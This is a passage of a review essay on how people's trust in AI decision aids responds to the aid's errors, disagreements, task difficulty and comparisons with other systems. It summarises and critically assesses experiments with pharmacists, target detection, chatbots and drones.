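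Trust was much lower when the trainee and the AI disagreed. Timing had no significant effect on trust, though trainees who had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction were less confident in their final decisions. Without feedback, a trainee's own prediction is the main evidence about whether the AI is right, so trainees who believe their own answer have reason to doubt an AI that disagrees. Trust may also account for some of the agreement, because trainees who saw the AI's prediction first could simply follow it, and those who trusted it would do so more often.

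Disagreement therefore seems to have no fixed effect on trust. When the trainees could not tell who was right, disagreement was associated with lower trust. In the memory task, a correct aid gained more trust when it disagreed with the person than when it agreed. A person who learns the answer can trust the aid more or less after a disagreement, depending on whether the aid was right.

### A wrong answer given with confidence

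An aid can also appear more or less certain when it makes an error. In *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025), 30 pharmacists checked 100 bottles with AI advice on the screen from the start. The recognition software made 50 slightly different predictions for every picture. Half the pharmacists saw a histogram of the resulting probabilities, which was narrow and green when certainty was high and broad and multicoloured when it was low. The other half saw only the boxes for imprint, colour, shape and score line.

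Pharmacists with the histogram trusted the AI more at the end (p = .04 on a one-sided test). They also lost more trust when it approved a misfilled bottle (d = 0.71). Kim and colleagues suggest that the pharmacists were reacting to a "confident" error, because the histogram had shown near certainty when the AI gave the wrong advice.

The opposite happened when the AI rightly rejected a misfill. Trust rose among pharmacists who did not see the histogram and fell among those who did. On 16 of the 22 misfills that the AI rejected, the histogram was broad and mixed in colour, and some pharmacists said this made them doubt the AI. A correct aid can therefore lose trust if its display suggests uncertainty, so a change in trust after a disagreement may partly reflect how the aid presented its objection, as well as whether the objection was justified.

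In the same experiment, trust fell more when the AI approved a misfill than when it rejected a good bottle (d = 0.48), though the difference was clear only among pharmacists who saw the histogram. A wrong approval can send the wrong medicine to a patient, while a wrong rejection only requires a second check. One pharmacist said the AI "should be there as a cautionary tool" and minded its wrong rejections less.

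However, each pharmacist saw only two wrongly approved misfills, and everyone saw the same bottles in the same order, so the result may partly depend on those two pictures. Lester and colleagues' data on these pharmacists' decisions show how little two trials can support. Pharmacists with the histogram rejected the wrongly approved misfills 83.3% of the time, and those without it 76.7%. With 15 pharmacists and two bottles in each group, this is 25 decisions out of 30 against 23.

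The 2026 trial found the reverse, with wrong rejections lowering trust more than wrong approvals. When pharmacists saw the AI's assessment from the start, wrong rejections lowered trust by 16.0 points and wrong approvals by 12.8. When they saw it only after making their own decision, the drops were 17.8 and 9.6. It is therefore unclear which error pharmacists resent more.

### Why sharing an error might help or hurt

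Pharmacists who had wrongly rejected a correct fill seemed to lose less trust in the aid when it made the same error. The students lost the most trust when the aid agreed with a wrong answer, even more than when it contradicted a right one.

Kim and colleagues attribute the pharmacists' milder reaction to shared blame, since people who have just made the same mistake as the AI can hardly condemn it. This may explain their reaction to the wrongly rejected bottles, but the students had also made the mistake first and were not lenient. Nor were the pharmacists lenient when they and the AI had both let a misfill through. If people do share blame, they may stop when the aid's agreement has led them to leave a mistake uncorrected.

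Whether the final answer was right helps explain the students' results but makes the pharmacists' result harder to explain. When the AI agreed with a pharmacist's wrong decision, no pop-up appeared and the decision stood, so every shared error led to a wrong final decision. When the AI wrongly contradicted a correct decision, the pharmacist could still refuse to change it. Outcome bias should therefore make shared errors reduce trust more than wrong contradictions do. For correct fills, shared errors reduced trust less, so if that difference is real, something else must have outweighed the effect of the bad outcome.

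The potential harm from an error might explain why sharing the mistake softened the loss of trust only when the mistake was a needless rejection. Sending a good bottle back for checking is a nuisance, while approving a misfilled one is dangerous. But if harm were the explanation, trust should fall further after wrong approvals in general, and the two pharmacist trials had conflicting results on this. The largest loss, 18.1 points, followed needless rejections of bottles that the pharmacist had usually already judged correctly. Both trials were also simulations, so neither kind of error could affect a real patient. Errors did have a small real consequence for the students, who lost two points for each wrong response and whose bonus depended on performance.

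A fourth possibility fits more of the results than any of these. As in the memory task, people may judge the aid by whether its message pushed them towards the right answer or away from it. Incorrect reassurance pushed students away from correcting themselves, and their trust fell by 7.0 points. The wrong identification that still warned them pushed them towards correcting themselves, and their trust hardly changed. A false objection pushed pharmacists away from a correct decision, whereas the absence of a pop-up didn't push them either way. The approved misfills don't fit, because there the false objection reduced trust slightly less than silent agreement did, but that comparison is based on only 90 ratings.

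An experiment to distinguish between these reasons would need an aid that selects which of several options to recommend only after the participant has answered. Kim and colleagues' software already did something similar when it displayed the reference object whatever the student had picked. After a wrong first answer, the computer would randomly recommend either the same wrong option or a different wrong one. After some right first answers, it would recommend a wrong option. On a random half of the trials, the aid's recommendation would count as the final answer instead of the participant's choice, so all three cases would end equally badly on those trials.

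A difference between the two recommendations after a wrong first answer would then show the effect of agreement. To isolate the contrast effect, the experimenter could compare right and wrong first answers when the aid recommended a wrong option that differed from the participant's answer in both cases, provided the trials were equally difficult. The experimenter could vary the points at stake to test whether the consequences of errors matter. Some participants would have to see the recommendation on every trial and others only when the aid disagreed with them, because otherwise the effect of being interrupted could again be mistaken for the effect of being contradicted.

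## When the aid fails at something easy

If people judge an aid against themselves, they should lose more trust in it when it fails at something they would have found easy than when it fails at something they would have found hard. This easy-error hypothesis resembles the contrast effect for failures, which had only marginal support in the memory task. But researchers can test the easy-error hypothesis without waiting to see what each participant gets right, because they can decide in advance which items are easy and which ones the aid gets wrong.

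Yang and colleagues could not randomly assign right and wrong first answers. But an experimenter who sets the difficulty can randomly assign people to an aid that fails on easy items or to one that fails equally often on hard items. The two groups should then differ only in whether the aid fails on easy or hard items, and everyone sees enough failures to react to.

Even when experimenters set the difficulty, easy and hard failures can differ in other ways that affect trust. Suppose each trial has two possible answers, and people working alone are right on 95% of easy trials and 60% of hard ones (the numbers are made up). An aid that failed on ten easy trials would contradict a correct judgement 9 or 10 times, compared with about 6 times on ten hard trials, so easy failures also bring more disagreement. Easy failures may also be better evidence that the aid is poor, in which case trust could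 fall further after them even if nobody compared the aid with themselves.

### Missed targets and unnoticed mistakes

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) tested the hypothesis in two experiments where people looked for targets with an automated aid. In the first, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult trials, and the errors could be misses or false alarms.

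In both experiments, people whose aid made errors on easy trials trusted it less. They also disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they presumably needed it most. Generalising from the easy trials hurt them in the first experiment, because the aid that missed easy targets had not been missing the difficult ones. These participants also began to report targets on weaker evidence, and they performed worse overall than people whose aid made errors only on difficult trials. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

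The result covers reliance as well as reported trust, so it is stronger evidence than a rating alone. But people may react less to an aid's errors on difficult tasks because they don't notice them. Someone who cannot find a target has little reason to think the aid has missed one, unless somebody points it out.

*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this can matter. Participants read 30 sentences by people describing a laptop or a jacket they wanted to buy. Each sentence came with a label, "laptop" or "jacket", and participants said whether the label was correct. Some sentences were easy to classify, such as one asking for lots of pockets and a hood. Others were difficult, and some were impossible, such as one that mentioned only "a new cheap one". Three sets of labels each contained eight mistakes, so all were 73% accurate, but the mistakes were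 on different sentences.

| Where the eight mistakes fell | Labels participants accepted | Accuracy they estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| easy sentences | 64% | 66% |
| difficult sentences | 79% | 73% |
| impossible sentences | 86% | 78% |

Participants received no feedback, and several said that they accepted the label when in doubt. They accepted 22 percentage points more of the labels on impossible sentences than on easy ones, but their estimate of the labels' accuracy was only 12 points higher. Noticing more of the mistakes on easy sentences could therefore explain the whole difference in estimated accuracy, even if each mistake they noticed lowered their estimate by the same amount. Participants did not know whether a person or a machine had produced the labels, so the experiment concerns judgements of accuracy more than trust in an aid.

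### Mistakes that participants could not overlook

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) avoided the problem of unnoticed errors by telling people whether the AI had succeeded. They measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. Another 911 participants estimated the chance that ChatGPT would solve one problem, learned whether it had solved a different one, and then estimated the first again. A further 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person.

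Before they learned anything about its performance, participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. When a problem was 10 percentage points harder for people, their estimate of performance fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and by 6.5 points for another person. Learning of a failure then lowered their estimates more if people found the failed problem easy. This supports the hypothesis for beliefs about performance after a single result that nobody could miss.

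Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers parents' questions on a website. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. The researchers paired real conversations in which parents asked the same question and got equally useless answers, but one misunderstanding was more reasonable by human standards. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might be told where in the car to install it, or might be told about baby food. About 450 current or expecting parents saw the reasonable mistakes, and about as many saw the unreasonable ones.

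Trust fell 75% further after the unreasonable mistakes. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or one to parenting articles, and 39% of those who had seen unreasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others (p = .005). Dreyfuss and Raux also found that 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot afterwards. That difference is fragile (about 6 people against 15, p = .045), so the choice of link is better evidence that the kind of mistake affected use. Unreasonable misunderstandings and failures at easy tasks are both mistakes that few people would make, though they are not quite the same.

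### Paying to use an AI that draws diagrams

The most direct recent test found no clear effect. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, studied the "jagged frontier" of AI, its tendency to fail at some things people find easy while succeeding at others they find hard. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 577 American adults.

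Each participant first watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. For each one, they saw a sketch and a written instruction to the tool, bet on whether it would succeed, and then saw the result. The simplest diagram was a row of three boxes, and the most complex had seven boxes and a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five diagrams, which were either the simplest or the most complex of the ten. Participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty and then a summary of the tool's errors, so that the pattern would be easy to spot.

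Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with instructions they would write themselves. Each success would earn them 50 cents. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under this rule, participants do best by bidding exactly what the chance is worth to them, so the bids measure reliance.

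The bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. They averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, though the difference before rounding is about 1 cent. The intervals in the table are approximate because they were calculated from the published differences, standard errors and test statistics.

| Comparison | Difference in bids | 95% interval | Published one-sided p |
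|---|---|---|---|
| one error minus three errors | 3 cents | 0.5 to 5.5 | .009 |
| three errors minus five errors | 2 cents | 0 to 4 | .028 |
| hard errors minus easy errors | 1 cent | −1 to 3 | .161 |
| extra effect of easy errors when there were several | −1 cent | −7 to 5 | .733 |

People used the aid less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, even when the aid made several.

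Anthis and colleagues report support for one related hypothesis, that easy errors reduce use at least as much as two additional hard errors. They tested whether bids after three easy errors were less than 5 cents above bids after five hard ones. But two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents overall, so the hypothesis could pass this test even if difficulty made no difference. The matching comparison between one easy error and three hard ones narrowly missed significance.

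### After an "obvious" mistake

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) examined what people do on the next task after the AI seems to have made an obvious mistake. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the unknown way the AI arrives at its advice.) Their 377 participants looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the chance that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could revise their estimate.

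Participants didn't learn the right answers during the task, so a "mistake" here means advice the participant thought was wrong. Kovach and colleagues counted an obvious mistake when the participant had put the chance at 10% or less or at 90% or more, the AI contradicted this, and the participant then changed the estimate by at most 5 percentage points. They also required that the participant had revised an estimate at least once before. These mistakes occurred 3,122 times, in about 5% of all rounds.

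On the face after an obvious mistake by the AI, participants revised their estimate in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% after other rounds. They moved 3.6 percentage points towards the AI's advice on average, compared with 7.1. An obvious mistake seems to roughly halve the AI's influence.

However, under this definition, someone who rarely moves the slider will produce many "obvious mistakes" and will also rarely move it on the next face, whatever the AI has just done. Kovach and colleagues therefore compared participants with themselves and controlled for the round, the participant's first estimate and the AI's recommendation. The gap in how often people revised shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7 and was no longer significant (p = .18). The drop in movement towards the advice shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7 but remained significant (p = .02).

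There may therefore be a small discouraging effect, but most of the raw drop comes from differences between participants. The analysis also cannot show how people react when they know the AI was wrong. The AI was right about 76% of the time and participants' first estimates about 62%, so some of the AI's "mistakes" must have been the participants' own. Many participants apparently doubted themselves when the AI contradicted them. When they had put the chance of "over 21" at 10% or less and the AI recommended that answer, their average estimate rose from 2.5% to 31.8%.

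### Why the results disagree

One possible explanation is that easy errors change what people say about an aid more than what they do with it. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens, which found that greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised dependence on the aid. The diagram experiment hints at the same pattern. Participants answered questions before and after it about how useful they find AI, and their answers became less favourable after easy errors than after hard ones (one-sided p = .036).

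This is thin evidence, because some of the questionnaire's statements, such as "Using AI increases my productivity", concern AI in general rather than the diagram tool. Anthis and colleagues also didn't test whether errors affected the questionnaire answers more than the bids. And easy errors, or their nearest equivalent, did affect behaviour in the target-detection experiments and in parents' choice of link. Easy errors therefore affect more than ratings, but it remains unclear whether they affect use less than trust.

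The kind of task cannot alone explain the missing effect. Madhavan and colleagues studied detection and Anthis and colleagues studied generation, but Dewey also generates its answers, and parents reacted to the kind of mistake it made. A more promising explanation is the difference in what participants did themselves. People searching for targets could compare the aid's judgement with their own, whereas people watching the diagram tool had only a sketch and somebody else's instruction to compare its output with. The hard diagrams demanded more effort, but participants could probably have drawn even the seven-box one by hand. If the effect depends on thinking "I would have got that right", participants in the diagram experiment had about as much reason to think so after hard errors as after easy ones.

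The diagram experiment also held the number of errors fixed, so a tool that failed on easy diagrams necessarily succeeded on more of the hard ones. On the contrast account, the easy failures should cost extra trust, but the hard successes should earn extra trust. The average adjustments from the memory task show that the two could almost cancel out:

failure where the person was right, success where the person was wrong: −5.0 + 1.9 = −3.1

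failure where the person was wrong, success where the person was right: −4.2 + 1.2 = −3.0

The sums assume that people get easy items right and hard items wrong, which is too simple. Still, they show that contrast effects can occur on individual trials even when a study finds no effect on overall use. But in the field experiment with Dewey, the two groups differed only in the failures they saw, so there were no impressive successes to offset the failures. This explanation fits the first target-detection experiment less well, because the aid that failed on easy trials lost trust even though it did better on the difficult ones.

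People may also use easy errors to work out when to rely on an AI. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people made predictions in two tasks and chose which ones to delegate to an AI. They were given a useful rule for one task but not for the other, which was much harder. When the AI systematically failed at the task participants could do well, those who delegated predictions in the harder task relied on it there more appropriately. Under the easy-error hypothesis, the failures should have reduced their trust in the AI's help with the harder task too. A clear division of labour may have prevented this, and the ordered diagrams may likewise have made the tool's weakness easy to learn.

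Statistical power explains part of the uncertainty. Anthis and colleagues planned for an effect of about 5 cents. Their interval excludes an effect that large but not one of 3 cents, which is about how much two additional errors lowered bids. The bids could also have missed a noticeable difference in how reliable people thought the tool was, because they changed little with its failure rate. If the new diagrams were like the old ones and participants wrote good instructions, raising the failure rate from 10% to 50% would lower the tool's value from 45 cents per attempt to 25, but bids fell by only 6 cents.

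Finally, people may have come to expect AI to fail at simple tasks, so these errors no longer surprise them. Anthis and colleagues found some support for this in an unplanned follow-up analysis. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, bids after five errors were roughly 10 cents lower when the errors were on easy tasks. Participants who followed AI more closely did not show this difference.

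The subgroup result is less certain than its p-value (below .001) suggests. Each of the six conditions had only about 96 people, and only a fraction of them rarely encountered AI. Yet the published standard errors for these comparisons are hardly larger than the one for the whole sample, perhaps because the analysis treated each person's bids as independent. Nobody has run the same easy-error experiment on people before and after they became familiar with generative AI, so changed expectations remain a possible explanation with little direct evidence.

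## Comparing one automated system with another

Watching one automated system fail may change how a person judges the next one. If they compare a good system with the failed one, the failure should raise their trust in the good system, which is contrast. If they instead take the failure as evidence about machines in general, it should lower that trust, which is assimilation. People can also compare a system with a human adviser or with the performance they expected.

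### Self-driving cars, then a power plant or a factory

Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026), in *Remotely seeing is believing*, predicted assimilation but found signs of contrast. They recruited 83 adults, most of them students, and 75 completed two sessions a week apart. In the first session, they watched a half-hour video of self-driving cars. About half saw the cars drive well, and the rest saw them change into the wrong lane, turn into traffic and make other mistakes. In the second session, they watched half an hour of either a power plant or a robotic assembly line working properly. Participants only watched these machines and received no advice from them, and trust in systems people observe may differ from trust in aids they use.

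Before and after each video, participants answered 18 questions about the system on five-point scales. Jin and colleagues added up the answers to get a trust score, although none of the questions contained the word "trust". In the first session, the score fell after the bad driving and rose after the good driving. After the second video, scores were higher on average in the two groups that had seen bad driving in the first session, although the researchers had expected those groups' scores to stay lower.

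They compared each of these two groups with each of the two groups that had seen good driving. The "largest gap" in the table is the largest difference, at any score, between the shares of the two groups being compared that scored at or below it. A gap of 0.56 is 56 percentage points.

| After failing cars, watched | After good cars, watched | People | Largest gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power plant | power plant | 20 and 17 | 0.20 | .745 |
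| assembly line | assembly line | 17 and 21 | 0.56 | .004 |
| power plant | assembly line | 20 and 21 | 0.20 | .832 |
| assembly line | power plant | 17 and 17 | 0.53 | .016 |

Two of the four comparisons are significant, and both involve the same 17 people, who saw the cars fail and then watched the assembly line. Both would narrowly remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests. But only the first two rows compare people who watched the same second video. One shows a large difference and the other almost none, so the evidence for contrast depends on a single group.

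That group may have been unusual for another reason. Each group watched together on one video call, and its members could see one another's chat messages and reactions. A few enthusiastic viewers could have raised everybody's scores, so the 17 scores may not be independent. Jin and colleagues argue that peer influence cannot have created their results, because trust rose in some groups and fell in others even though members of every group could see their peers' comments. This is a good argument for the first session, but it doesn't apply to the second, in which all four groups watched a machine working well and became more trusting. In the group that stands out, everyone whose score changed gave a higher score after the video.

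The researchers suggest that the failing cars lowered expectations, which the second system then exceeded. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and one of their measurements fits it poorly. At the start of the second session, the four groups did not differ significantly in their trust in the power plant or the assembly line. If the cars had lowered expectations of machines in general, the people who saw them fail should have started with less trust. Jin and colleagues themselves infer from the similar starting scores that participants did not transfer their trust from one kind of machine to another. However, with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

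Contrast could also work without lowering expectations, if seeing a well-run factory reminded people of the badly driven cars. The contrast would then affect only the scores given after the video. Comparing how much each group's trust rose during the second session would test either version, because it removes any initial differences between the groups. The published tests compare only the final scores, but the anonymised data are public.

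Every participant had seen either good or bad driving first, so even if the difference is real, it may have arisen because the good driving lowered trust in the assembly line, not because the bad driving raised it.

### Pleasant and unpleasant pictures

Rice, Trafimow and colleagues (2008), in *Impact of the Contrast Effect on Trust Ratings and Behavior*, measured trust after showing people positive or negative images, rather than comparing two systems. In the first of three experiments, the images changed how much participants said they trusted others. In the second, they also changed trusting behaviour for an extended period. In the third, the researchers found no effect on a visual search task that did not involve trust in automation, which suggests that the images had not simply made people more or less attentive.

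These results could reflect contrast or priming. In priming, an image brings to mind related feelings or ideas that influence the next judgement. After an unpleasant image, contrast should make the next thing seem more trustworthy, while priming should make it seem less so. According to the abstract, the images changed trust, but it doesn't include the direction of the change, so the word "contrast" in the title is the only sign of which effect occurred.

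Even a shift in the direction of contrast would not show that people compare one automated system with another. An image has no record of right and wrong answers to compare with an aid's, so a general change of mood is at least as plausible an explanation.

Later attempts to change trust in a machine with images had little success. In *Manipulating users' trust of autonomous products with affective priming*, people saw positive or negative images before using an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. The images had no significant overall effect on their trust in the Echo, though how well they thought it performed did affect their trust. A companion experiment, *manipulating trust of autonomous products with affective priming*, added neutral images and used a mock-up of the Echo. It found no significant overall effect on people's propensity to trust either.

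### One faulty aid among reliable ones

The evidence for assimilation is more extensive and comes mostly from studies of people who use several aids at once, such as an operator who watches a row of gauges, each with its own fault detector. Mator and Piper, in *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, describe two ways people might respond when one aid is faulty. With component-specific trust, people judge each aid by its own reliability. With system-wide trust, the errors of one aid lower trust in all of them, including those that never fail. Researchers also call this contagion or the pull-down effect.

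*Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) tested this with four gauges and aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Participants performed better when they received information and feedback about the aids. But judging by how often they agreed with each aid, a measure of reliance, they still treated the aids largely as a unit.

In another group of studies, people imagined a flight on which one device failed. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, the device was the system that releases the oxygen masks. Trust in the aircraft's other automated devices also fell, in most cases nearly as much as trust in the masks, although the devices were logically independent. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) replicated this effect, known as system-wide trust, and found that it was more common among people who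 have negative feelings when automated devices fail. Imagined flights probably favour assimilation, because participants know nothing else about the other devices and may suspect that the airline neglects its maintenance.

Experienced operators may be less susceptible to the pull-down effect. Mator and Piper describe a study of fighter pilots, 16 of whom had been recruited at the time, who flew a cockpit simulator with four drones. In some scenarios, one drone lagged behind the formation before correcting itself. At the end of each scenario, the pilot chose one drone to strike a valuable target. According to PsyPost's *study on fighter pilots and drone swarms*, the pilots could tell reliable drones from unreliable ones, which suggests that training or experience can limit the effect. However, the choice of drone can't show whether a pilot trusted the other drones less, because a pilot who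 had lost some trust in all four would still pick one that had not lagged. The pilots' separate trust ratings are better suited to detecting a general loss of trust.

### Two aids side by side

*Moderators Of Trust And Reliance Across Multiple Decision Aids* (Ross, 2008) reports a test of both effects. In the largest of its four experiments, 329 people watched two video feeds from robots searching an office building and looked for terrorists, unconscious civilians and bombs. Each feed came with recommendations from a "teammate" that was right either 75% or 95% of the time. Some participants had two equally reliable teammates, and others had one at each level.

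Ross also varied what participants believed their teammates were. Some saw pictures of two identical robots, some of two different robots, and some of two students who had supposedly done the task earlier. The students' faces were computer-made averages of many faces. After 60 trials, participants rated their overall trust in each teammate from 1 to 9. Each average below comes from about 33 people.

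| Teammates | 75% beside 75% | 75% beside 95% | 95% beside 95% | 95% beside 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two identical robots | 5.63 | 5.67 | 7.21 | 6.63 |
| two different robots | 5.71 | 6.15 | 7.34 | 6.64 |
| two humans | 5.40 | 6.30 | 6.65 | 7.21 |

People trusted reliable robots less when the robots worked beside an unreliable one, which is assimilation. The drop was significant for different robots (p = .036) but not for identical ones (one-sided p = .07). Assimilation also raised trust in the unreliable human by 0.9 points when that human had a reliable partner (one-sided p = .009).

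Only trust in the reliable human shifted away from the standard, rising about half a point when that human worked beside an unreliable colleague. Ross calls this increase significant in the discussion, but the test reported in the results does not support that (p = .16). The evidence that humans and robots shifted differently is stronger. By a rough calculation from the published statistics, the human shift and the average robot shift differ by 1.2 points, with a p-value of about .01. However, nobody predicted this particular difference, and much of it comes from unusually low trust in two reliable humans working together.

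Participants' behavior also counts against contrast. They agreed with a reliable teammate less often when the other was unreliable, even when both were supposedly human. So they gave the reliable human higher trust ratings but relied on that teammate less. They did not follow the unreliable teammate more, despite rating it higher. Ross suggests that having two teammates of unequal quality made people more willing to disagree with both. Another possibility is that people gave their trust ratings from memory at the end, while reliance built up trial by trial.

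Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, offer stronger evidence that people generalise more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's. They ran 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants on the use of AI in government, for example in allocating benefits. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) similarly claims that people judge all AIs for the moral conduct of one. If people see a human official as an individual but an algorithm as a member of a group, assimilation should be stronger between machines than between people.

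### Expectation as a standard

People can also compare an aid with what they expected of it. Suppose two users see the same aid give the right answer 90% of the time, but one expected 99% and the other expected 75%. If they judge the aid against their expectations, the one who expected 75% should trust it more.

Many researchers think that people hold machines to a very high standard, which they call the perfect automation schema. Mator and Piper's questionnaire for the pilots covers different parts of this schema with the statements "Automated systems have 100% perfect performance" and "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken". People who believe the first are likely to be disappointed because their standard is so high. For people who believe the second, even a single mistake would be disastrous for trust, because they don't accept that a machine can be good but imperfect.

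Some experiments support the idea that people start with a high standard for machines. Ross describes one by Dzindolet and others (2001) in which people worked with either a human or a machine partner to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Participants expected the machine to be more accurate before they began, but after practice their expectations of the two partners no longer differed. If expectations adjust this quickly, contrast with them should be strongest in the first few trials.

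It is less clear that people judge machines more harshly than humans for falling short. Ross predicted that they would, but found that after a teammate made an obvious mistake, participants were less likely to agree with its next recommendation if they thought it was human than if they thought it was a robot. There was no such difference after mistakes on difficult items. Perhaps people attribute a human's obvious mistake to carelessness and a robot's to a glitch. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues also note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that recent research has contradicted the earlier evidence for the schema.

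People's judgments of a machine may depend on what they regard as normal, as well as on how accurate they expect it to be. The Week's *As the status quo shifts we're becoming more forgiving* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers told participants whether humans or algorithms were traditionally used for a task, then asked them to judge a mistake by one or the other. Participants judged the algorithm's mistakes more harshly when humans were the norm. When algorithms were the norm, they were more forgiving of the algorithm and harsher on humans who made the same mistakes.

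People forgave an algorithm's mistakes more when algorithms had long been used for the job. Kahneman and Miller's norm theory fits this finding better than a simple comparison with expected accuracy, under which those mistakes should be more disappointing because long use suggests that the algorithm does the job well. According to norm theory, when an unconventional choice goes wrong, it is easy to think that the usual method would have worked. An AI that fails in a role new to machines may therefore lose more trust than one that makes the same mistake in an established role.

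### An AI that corrects a human adviser

When an AI catches an expert's mistake, the person receiving the advice can easily judge the AI against the expert. If a contrast effect occurs, the AI should look better beside the expert who erred. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* tested a similar situation with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser.

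In half the conditions, the student chose a course that broke the rules and the adviser failed to notice. Later, the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book, the adviser asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or an AI monitoring the conversation pointed out the mistake without being asked. The other conditions had the same arrangements but no mistake. Every version ended with a valid schedule, and each participant saw only one version.

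The adviser's mistake reduced trust in the adviser on every measure, including ratings of expertise, integrity and benevolence, and made people less willing to use the adviser again. But participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it had corrected a mistake than when there had been nothing to correct. This is surprising, because the AI had both outperformed the adviser and shown that it could do its job.

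The null result doesn't rule out a small contrast effect. Only 109 participants rated an AI, so the experiment had about a 73% chance of detecting even a medium-sized effect. The study also reports Bayesian evidence against some effects, but that evidence is about whether it mattered how the AI became involved and doesn't directly test whether correcting a mistake earned the AI more trust. The AI was also always right when it intervened, so participants had little reason to distrust it in any condition.

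The adviser's ratings also test for a contrast effect. If the AI made the adviser look worse by comparison, trust in the adviser should have fallen more when the AI caught the mistake than when the adviser did. The averages generally went the other way. Trust fell most when the adviser worked alone and least when the AI monitored the conversation automatically, but these differences were not significant. The safeguard may have made the mistake seem less serious, or the pattern may be due to chance.

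The AI may have gained nothing because the students, unlike participants in the memory task, encountered it only once, could not check its answer independently and dealt mainly with the human. The researchers suggest that the students held the adviser responsible for the whole process, but did not measure this directly.

### Conditions that favour contrast or assimilation

Assimilation seems more likely when people see two systems as parts of one thing, as with the gauges on one panel or the oxygen masks on one aircraft. Ross summarises an experiment by Muir and Moray (1996) in which distrust spread between parts of a simulated plant that were related in structure, function or cause, but not indiscriminately across the plant. A self-driving car and an assembly line have no such connection, which may be why Jin and colleagues found no sign that distrust carried over.

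This rule can't be complete, because Ross's reliable robots lost at least as much trust beside a different type of robot as beside an identical one. Participants may still have grouped both types together as robots. How people group the systems probably matters more than how similar the machines are, but experimenters rarely ask participants how they group them.

How much people know about a system also seems to affect how they judge it. Airline passengers who know nothing about a device can judge it only by the devices around it. A similar pattern appears in *Contrast and assimilation effects on consumers' trust in internet companies*, which examined how the surrounding links on a web page affect trust in a company. Unfamiliar companies could gain trust from appearing among familiar ones (assimilation), and, at least with inexperienced consumers, familiar companies could gain trust from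 appearing among unfamiliar ones (contrast). By the same logic, contrast between automated systems should occur only when the system being judged has a clear record of its own, such as half an hour of faultless operation.

Timing may also contribute. Participants in the gauge and robot experiments dealt with several aids at once, while Jin and colleagues left a week between the two systems. Ratings of faces follow the same pattern, with assimilation when the faces appear together and contrast when they appear one after another. If all these conditions work as they seem to, a faulty parking assistant should lower a driver's trust in the same car's lane-keeping system, but raise the driver's trust in another manufacturer's car that performs well a week later. The evidence for the first prediction is much stronger than for the second, which rests mainly on the 17 people who watched the assembly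 line.

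## Whether the contrast effect is an error of judgement

Yang and colleagues call their participants rational for trusting the aid more after a success and less after a failure. They call them irrational for letting their own answer and the final result change the size of the adjustment. The abstract of Yang and colleagues' 2016 study implies the standard behind this verdict, which is that trust should depend only on the quality of the recommendation. The case against the contrast effect then has three steps:

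1. Trust in an aid should follow its accuracy, meaning how often it is right.
2. The person's own answer does not change whether the aid was right.
3. So the person's own answer should not change how far trust moves.

The conclusion is correct if every success is equally good evidence of the aid's accuracy. It does not hold if the person's own answer shows how much a success or failure reveals about the aid, or if trust should depend on something other than accuracy.

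### Counting successes and failures

Suppose an aid has the same chance of being right on every trial, whatever the item. A user who does not know this chance can estimate it by counting. If the user's initial belief is worth 8 successes and 2 failures, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

expected accuracy = successes / (successes + failures)

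This is 80% at the start, 82% (9/11) after one more success, and 73% (8/11) after one more failure. The formula does not include the user's own answer, so a success should raise trust by the same 2 points whether the user's unaided answer was right or wrong. By this standard, both contrast effects are errors.

The same calculation shows, however, that negativity bias, a stronger reaction to failures than to successes, is not an error in itself. One failure lowers the estimate by 7 points and one success raises it by only 2, because a failure is more surprising from an aid that is usually right. A user who expects 75% accuracy should react three times as strongly to a failure as to a success, which is close to the ratio in the memory task.

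In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (2013), Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues studied a task in which counting was the best strategy. While in a brain scanner, 25 people bet on whether a person or a computer algorithm would correctly predict the rise or fall of an imaginary asset. Each predictor had a fixed chance of being right, regardless of how the asset was doing.

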